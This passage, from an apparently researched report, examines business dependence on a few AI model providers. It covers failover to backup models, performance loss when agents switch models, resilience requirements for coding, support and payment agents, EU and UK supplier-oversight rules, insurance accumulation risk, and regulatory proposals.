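| Safe stop | Prevents harm, but work waits | Prevents harm, but work waits | Helps only once somebody notices | Buys time |

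The same model through another cloud is the closest substitute and needs the fewest changes to instructions and tools. Salesforce and GitLab both rely on this approach. *Running a Reliable Service over Unreliable Parts* (Bhatt, 2025) explains that the software company Intercom also uses it for its customer-service agent, Fin. If every supplier of a model fails or lacks capacity, Intercom moves requests to a similar model from another developer, as it did during an OpenAI outage on June 10, 2025. Switching clouds alone would not have helped in June 2026, when Amazon's and Anthropic's customers both lost access to Fable 5.

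A fallback model from the same provider can fail at the same time as the model it is meant to replace. IsDown's *Several GPT models degraded* (2026), a copy of GitHub's notice, reports that seven GPT models failed together in GitHub's assistant for 31 minutes on July 25, 2026.

A backup from another provider protects against more kinds of failure, but a company must arrange it in advance. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, Tauschek advises companies to test the backup's tool calls, safety rules, speed and cost, and to check where it will store their data.

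An in-house model runs on weights that nobody outside the firm can change or switch off, but the firm must pay for chips that may sit idle, needs staff to run them, and may have to accept a weaker model. A simpler program costs far less. For example, a few lines of code could refund the original price of every lamp on the recall list. The ten customers in the batch would then not need a language model, though unusual complaints would have to wait.

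People can handle those complaints, but not many at once. Bhatt says Fin resolves up to 70% of its customers' conversations. At that rate, staff normally deal with the other 30%, so a full outage more than triples their work.

Capacity is also the main limit on the model-based options. A pay-per-use standby account costs almost nothing when idle, but the provider may reject requests when many firms switch to it at once. Intercom arranges enough capacity with its suppliers to handle two to three times Fin's normal traffic, which Bhatt says is "not easy to come by". It also keeps a separate pool of capacity for Fin so that less urgent work, such as translation, cannot use it up. A shop could similarly reserve capacity for customers waiting in a chat and let its refund batches queue.

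### What a task loses when it changes models

Vendors mostly report availability. Salesforce credits its failover design with 99.99% availability, or about four minutes of downtime a month. Intercom promises 99.8% for Fin, which allows about 86 minutes. On June 24, 2025, a provider's fault made Fin slow or caused it to return errors for 15 minutes, according to IsDown's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025). This happened even though Intercom had used its failover two weeks earlier. An outage of that length is still within Intercom's target. Neither company reports how many tasks finished correctly after a switch.

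Researchers have measured part of what is missing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses that accept models from any provider. The table shows results for 63 hard command-line tasks in two of the harnesses:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |

A firm using OpenHands that switched from Claude to GPT would lose 8 percentage points. A firm using PI that switched from GPT to Claude would lose 30, and its cost per task would rise from $4.66 to $20.28. The 8-point gap is only five tasks and could be due to chance, but the 30-point gap is unlikely to be.

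Some of these differences come from small details of the harness. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command can hang forever if the model doesn't set one. GPT usually did. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failed action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit instruction with the content missing. Losses also depend on the task. In OpenHands, replacing Claude with GLM-5.3 lowered the score by 16 points on the command-line tasks but only 1.5 on a set of professional tasks.

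Tuning a harness to one model can make switching harder. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered another's success on security tasks by 12 points. It raised a weaker model's success by 25 points, but that model gained 32 from a harness of its own. In *MemoHarness* (2026), however, a harness tuned on GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 10 points on average. General improvements probably carry over to other models, but fixes for one model's quirks may not. A firm that expects to switch can choose a harness that suits several models. Of the harnesses compared in *When Agents Fail* (2026), OpenCode worked about equally well with all three models, though another harness was better for one of them.

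The evidence on instructions is similar. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tuned instructions for each of 11 models and tried them on the others, whose accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, though some instructions failed completely. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts to the shortest version that still worked for one model. Prompts cut for one Gemma model worked about 97% of the time on five other models, while those cut for one Qwen model failed on all five. The shop may save money by trimming its instructions, but it should keep the full version for the backup.

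Switching models in the middle of a conversation can itself affect performance. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model begin a conversation and another give the last reply, using nine models from several providers. They compared the results with those of the second model handling the whole conversation. On a test of following instructions, 18 of the 72 possible switches made a statistically significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance. The effects ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. Gains were common when a strong model began the conversation and a weak one finished it.

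Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found a likely reason. In shopping, travel and search tasks, models copied the working habits they saw in the record. A small model that inherited a larger one's record wrote more detailed searches and checked its work more often, while the larger model became less careful after inheriting the small one's record. The best form of record therefore depends on the direction of the switch:

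| Share of remaining tasks completed | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model hands over to smaller | 29% | 15% |
| Smaller model hands over to larger | 24% | 30% |

These are averages for two Qwen models. Ganz and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. If the shop's backup is weaker than its main model, the backup should get the full record when the outage begins. When the main model returns to a task, it should get a summary of what the backup did and a complete and exact list of payments.

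Safety behaviour can change too. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that three models still complied 97.1%, 94.5% and 93.8% of the time after coming under pressure. The model with the lowest compliance failed more than twice as often as the one with the highest, 6.2% of the time compared with 2.9%. A shop whose customers learn to insist on refunds could notice that difference within a day.

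Most of these experiments compare models while services are working and capacity is ample. Real failovers add overload, half-finished actions and hurried staff, so actual losses may be larger than the measured ones. But a firm that has adapted its instructions to the backup model should lose less than these studies suggest, since most of them changed only the model.

### Requirements for three agents

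The right fallback depends on whether a late result or a wrong one does more harm. The values below are judgements for a medium-sized firm:

| | Coding agent | Customer-service agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable downtime | One working day | Five minutes | Until the next payment deadline |
| Minimum independence | Saved work that does not depend on the provider | A second cloud with a separate login, then a second provider, then staff | Checks that use no language model, and staff who can pay by hand |
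| What to test | Stopping and resuming, and old tasks on another model | A full switch at busy times, and old conversations on the backup | Crashes just before and after a payment, and every limit |
| How often | Resuming at each harness release, another model each quarter | Monthly, and before any change of model, instructions or tools | At each release and at least monthly |

The coding agent mostly needs to be able to stop safely. Its files and checkpoints should sit on the firm's own systems so that it can resume after the outage. If the firm switches models, starting the task again is sometimes better than continuing it. When a strong Claude model took over from a weak one in the study by Ganz and colleagues, continuing with the full record of the weak model's work cost $1.61 per task. Discarding that work and starting again solved more tasks and cost $0.90 per task, including the cost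 of the discarded work. When the weak model took over from the strong one, continuing was worthwhile, since the weak model solved 66% of tasks, compared with 55% when it worked alone from the start.

A customer-service agent has people waiting, so the switch has to be automatic. GitLab's two to five minutes would use up the whole allowance even if an engineer started immediately. Wang (2025), in *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to*, writes that the support-software company Assembled had several customer-facing outages while it still switched by hand.

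To keep the backup ready, the firm could send it about 5% of ordinary conversations all year. This shows that the credentials work and gives a steady supply of results to compare. Before relying on a new backup, the firm should also replay old conversations up to the point where the backup would take over, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend.

A full switch tests things that replays cannot, such as usage limits and staff routines. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends causing faults deliberately at least monthly and running larger exercises every quarter, each with written pass criteria. Amazon sells a service for such tests, but the schedule seems sensible for an agent that customers use every day. Bhatt adds that as providers become more reliable, real outages will no longer test a failover system often enough.

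A wrong payment is usually worse than a late one, so the payment agent should stop by default. It should not change models halfway through a batch. After an outage, the software first compares its log with the bank's records, and a person decides what to do with any payment whose status is unclear. If a deadline is near, staff pay the urgent items by hand and record them under the same idempotency keys so the agent does not pay them again.

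It matters most here that the checks on the agent are independent of the agent. Ordinary code should enforce a maximum payment, a daily total and a list of permitted recipients, whichever model is running. These limits also contain the damage from a silent change to the model, which no failover system would notice but a daily replay of known cases can reveal. If the provider withdraws a model and the firm has to switch, the new model should only draft payments for a person to approve until it has passed the firm's tests. To be fairly sure that it makes serious mistakes in fewer than one payment in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 test payments with no serious mistakes.

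### Whether a backup costs more than it saves

A common objection is that a second provider costs more than the outages it prevents. For many firms that is true. Suppose a backup costs $20,000 a year in engineering, testing and fees, and removes nine tenths of the downtime. The firm breaks even if an hour of downtime costs it:

| Main provider's downtime | Hours a year | Hours avoided | Break-even cost per hour |
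|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 5.3 | 4.7 | $4,200 |
| 0.5% | 44 | 39 | $510 |

The two rates match the official figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs in the 90 days to September 4, 2026. At either rate, a shop that loses $50 an hour in staff time and goodwill should queue its refunds and apologise rather than buy this backup, while a support company that loses $5,000 an hour should buy it.

A backup's mistakes reduce its benefit. If the shop handles 100 requests an hour and the backup wrongly approves an extra 2% of them at $40 each, those mistakes cost a little over $3,000 in 39 hours. A firm can spend less on a backup by reaching the same model through a second cloud, which needs less new testing, or by reserving capacity only for urgent requests, which avoids paying for a full duplicate.

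The objection also counts only outages. A sudden withdrawal can last much longer, and moving an application to a new model often takes weeks. Suppose a firm faces one withdrawal in ten years and needs two weeks to move. That is 336 hours, or about 34 hours a year on average, more than six times the yearly downtime in the first row of the table. The firm can avoid most of this loss by keeping a second set of instructions and test results up to date for a model that another company controls, which requires neither reserved capacity nor automatic switching.

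## Rules and insurance for dependence on a few providers

A firm deciding whether to pay for a backup normally counts only its own losses. Suppose each hour of downtime costs a payment company $3,000 and costs its customers another $3,000, which the company doesn't have to repay. A backup that costs $20,000 a year and prevents 4.7 hours of downtime would save the company only $14,100, so the company won't buy it. If the company counted its customers' losses too, the saving would be $28,200 and the backup would be worth buying. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for cyberattacks that spread between firms. Each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far the harm can spread.

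Firms also have trouble seeing the risk they add. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, give three reasons a company may not know about a risk in the AI it uses. A supplier may keep information such as which companies share a data centre secret for commercial reasons. The supplier may also be unaware of the risk. Or the risk may appear only when several companies' products work together, for example if popular gateways all send displaced traffic to the same provider. They therefore argue that regulation should cover the companies that develop and adapt AI as well as those that use it.

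### What EU and UK rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides them with software, cloud computing or data analysis counts as a technology supplier. A company that sells them access to AI models should therefore count too.

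Before a bank signs a contract for a service that supports a critical function, Article 29 of the Act requires it to assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical services. Article 28 requires a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting the bank's customers. The bank must also keep a register of its technology contracts.

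These duties work best against a bank's dependence on a single supplier. If a bank uses two providers and doesn't know that they share a data centre, it cannot assess that shared dependence. Each assessment also covers only one bank, so a hundred banks could each reasonably decide that relying on the same provider is acceptable, without having to consider the others.

To deal with shared dependence, DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. The authorities consider a supplier's importance to the whole system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines.

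A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. If the supplier were a model provider, that order would cut off many firms at once, much as the June 2026 withdrawal order did. Some risk managers also question how far the regime extends to American parent companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

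In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them jointly. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says these suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. According to Tech Monitor, they must also run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly. The regulators can make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers.

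In both systems, the financial firm remains responsible for its suppliers. The shop is a retailer, so neither system covers its refund agent. If the shop's model provider fails, the shop can rely only on the terms of its contract.

### Which suppliers regulators oversee

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | November 18, 2025 | July 13, 2026 |
| Latest total | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | Include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
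| Others | Include IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | No | No |

The EU names come from National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, and the UK names come from Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

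Google is a partial exception to the absence of model providers, because its cloud company also sells Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft resell other developers' models. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon, overseers can ask Amazon about that service, provided it falls within their oversight. In the UK, oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, according to the government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

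If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic, oversight of Amazon covers at most the buildings and machines that Anthropic rents from Amazon. It doesn't cover Anthropic's own login, routing and serving software. Most of the OpenAI outages described earlier began in systems of this kind, and the Claude faults of August 2025 occurred in them too.

Overseers can also look at the companies that a designated supplier depends on. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests doing this through the supplier's subcontracting procedures. The law firm also notes that some companies missing from the EU list arguably meet the criteria, and that a global outage occurred on the day the list came out. A failure that day at Cloudflare, which was not on the list, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude.

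The EU may soon designate model developers. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said specialist AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct the EU's oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. A company might volunteer because oversight would reassure banks, although the FCA stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation.

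A model developer would not be an unusual choice in the UK, where the firms chosen include BlackRock, whose Aladdin software many investment firms use to manage their portfolios. Another is Form3, which runs its payment service on several clouds at once. It should therefore survive the failure of any one cloud, but its customers still depend on Form3 itself. An AI gateway would pose the same problem for regulators.

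### What authorities know about AI concentration

Financial authorities largely agree that depending on a few AI providers is dangerous. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that disruption at a widely used AI provider could threaten the financial system, especially if customers could not switch quickly to another. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. In the same review, Weistroffer (2026) found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, an outage could stop one bank's fraud checks and another's credit scoring at once.

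Financial authorities have little evidence about how large the danger is. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most were at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. In a UK survey from November 2024, three companies accounted for 44% of the times financial firms named an outside model provider. That figure does not measure how much critical work depended on each company.

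EU authorities have the contract registers, which they used to choose the 19 suppliers. A register can show that a bank pays a model provider, and sometimes that a software supplier pays one on the bank's behalf. But it is a poor guide to how many decisions depend on a model each day or where the work would go if the model failed.

Incident reports are similarly limited because they cover technology suppliers in general, so they cannot give the failure rate of model providers. Outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside supplier (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*).

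Regulators have also asked banks directly about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026).

Better data would not make the market less concentrated. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that a group of financial leaders convened by the Bank of England attributed concentration to "underlying characteristics" of AI supply. If they are right, new competitors probably won't solve the problem on their own.

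### Why insurers worry about shared providers

Insurance works well when claims are unrelated, because an insurer with many customers can predict its total claims for the year. Accumulation risk is the danger that one event causes claims from many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $50,000 after a serious AI failure, and each customer has a 1% chance of claiming in a given year. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $5 million, or $500 per policy. If failures are independent, claims will exceed 127 less than once in 200 years, so the insurer needs only about $1.4 million in reserve beyond the expected claims. If investors want an 8% return on that reserve, that adds about $11 to the cost of each policy.

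Now suppose 5,000 customers depend on provider A, 3,000 on B and 2,000 on C. Each provider has a 1% chance a year of a failure that makes all its customers claim, and the three fail independently. The expected cost is still $5 million a year. There are no claims in 97% of years, but if A fails, the insurer owes $250 million. To survive that, it needs about $245 million in reserve, and holding that reserve costs $1,960 per policy. The premium rises from about $510 to $2,460 before the insurer's other costs, although the average customer is no more likely to claim.

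Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can reduce this cost by combining the risk with unrelated ones such as storms. An insurer could also set premiums by provider. In this example, one more customer of A adds $50,000 to the worst case, while one more customer of C adds nothing. Higher premiums for A's customers would give them a reason to consider a smaller provider, which they otherwise lack. But the insurer would need to know which provider each customer's agents use, and the customer may not know.

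### Whether insurance pays for a model outage

Many insurance policies do not mention AI agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of the risk from agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning that older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability may cover it without mentioning it or including it in the premium. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions.

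The closest existing cover is in cyber policies, many of which pay for lost income when a technology supplier fails. The result depends on each policy's wording, but common terms would cause trouble in the cases described earlier:

| Event | Likely obstacle to a claim |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's outage of 6 hours and 42 minutes | Many policies pay only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours |
| The withdrawal of Fable 5 for more than two weeks | Policies often exclude losses from government orders |
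| Wrong refunds after a silent change | The service never stopped, and the loss is the shop's own money |

The CrowdStrike failure in 2024 suggests that insurance can leave most of the loss from a shared failure uncovered. Parametrix, which specialises in insuring cloud outages, estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would pay only 10% to 20% of that.

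A July 2026 proposal by Trout and colleagues aims for insurance policies that explicitly cover agents, with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. Its contributors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all endorse every claim. It recommends that insurers share a database of incidents, model AI catastrophes and test how customers' agents behave when something fails. It also recommends that regulators press insurers to end silent coverage by a set date.

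For now, however, the proposal advises insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers, on the grounds that they are uninsurable. The shop could then buy cover for its own agent's mistakes but not for an outage at its provider. That is a large gap, but if the exclusion is clear, the shop at least knows before an outage that it needs a fallback or savings, whereas with an ambiguous policy it might not learn this until a court rules on its claim.

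Insurers also need to agree on what counts as one event. Policies often use an aggregation clause, which treats losses with the same cause as a single loss with a single limit. On September 3, 2026, a firm could have lost access to both Claude and Grok. If the Memphis fault stopped both, the firm might have one claim. Otherwise, it might have two. Anthropic has not said what caused its outage, so the insurer and the firm could argue for a long time about how many claims there are. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify in advance what links losses together.

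The proposal also warns that insurers could make a disaster worse by withdrawing cover afterwards, as they did for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. For the largest AI risks, it suggests government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

### Proposals and their costs

The ECB advises financial firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Firms can do that only if providers disclose which data centres, clouds and network companies they use. One objection to disclosure is that a public map would help attackers choose a target. The locations of the largest sites are already public, but most of the information about which services would fail with each site is not.

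A regulator could keep that list confidential and tell a bank only whether its two providers share a critical site or supplier. This would give the bank most of what it needs without making the list public. The regulator would have to update the list often, since either side can end SpaceX's leases with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

Mandatory incident reports would also add fairly little work, because providers already investigate their serious outages. Trout and colleagues want companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and propose a separate system for voluntary, anonymous reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but its definition covers harms such as deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a three-hour outage would not normally qualify. A useful report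 would give the start and end times for each endpoint, the cause and any supplier involved. Such a report could have settled whether problems in Memphis caused Claude's outage.

A rule requiring providers to announce model changes is harder to design. Providers adjust their serving systems constantly, so customers could miss the important notices if they received one for every adjustment. Urgent security repairs cannot wait, and a provider cannot announce a fault that it doesn't know about, such as Anthropic's routing error in August 2025. A narrower rule could require notice of planned changes to weights, default settings and filters, and notice soon after urgent ones. Keeping the old version available for a few weeks would let customers test the new one, but it would use machines that providers may need for other customers.

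Joint exercises could show where traffic goes when a large provider fails, which reports cannot do. A committee of British MPs called in January 2026 for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. A full test could overload the other providers, so organisers could start by moving 5% of the largest provider's traffic. In the earlier three-provider example, this would use only 2 of the 15 points of spare capacity at the other two. Organisers could then increase the share in steps and stop when errors rose. They would also need simulations, because retries add little load until many requests fail, so a small test is not a safe basis for predicting a full outage.

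The most drastic option is to limit dependence on any single model. Nagaraj and Lee argue that reducing the shared risk requires such limits and that monitoring cannot remove it. The limits might have to be very strict. If providers had as little spare capacity as in the earlier example, even a 30% cap would leave the others unable to absorb the loss of one. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, splitting agents between two providers would bring only a modest benefit.

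Limits would also push some firms to weaker models. Suppose a sector makes a million automated decisions a day with a model that is wrong 2% of the time, and a cap moves half of them to a model that is wrong 3% of the time. The cap would cause 5,000 extra mistakes a day. It is worth those extra mistakes only where damage grows much faster than the number of firms affected, as might be true of payments.

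Security is another objection to using more providers, because each one may hold the bank's data. If two providers each have the same small, independent chance of a breach, using both instead of one nearly doubles the bank's chance of a breach. Supervisors have also asked questions about Chinese-built models, which suggests that they may not welcome every alternative, though some of the strongest models a bank could run on its own machines are Chinese.

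UK regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If regulators charged small providers the same amount as large ones, they could make the market more concentrated, because a large provider can spread the charge over more customers.

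A milder rule than a cap would let each firm choose its main model and require tested fallbacks only for critical functions. Regulators could also use the contract registers to steer firms with the same main provider toward different backups, as suggested earlier. These measures would burden firms much less than moving half of a sector's daily work to a weaker model.
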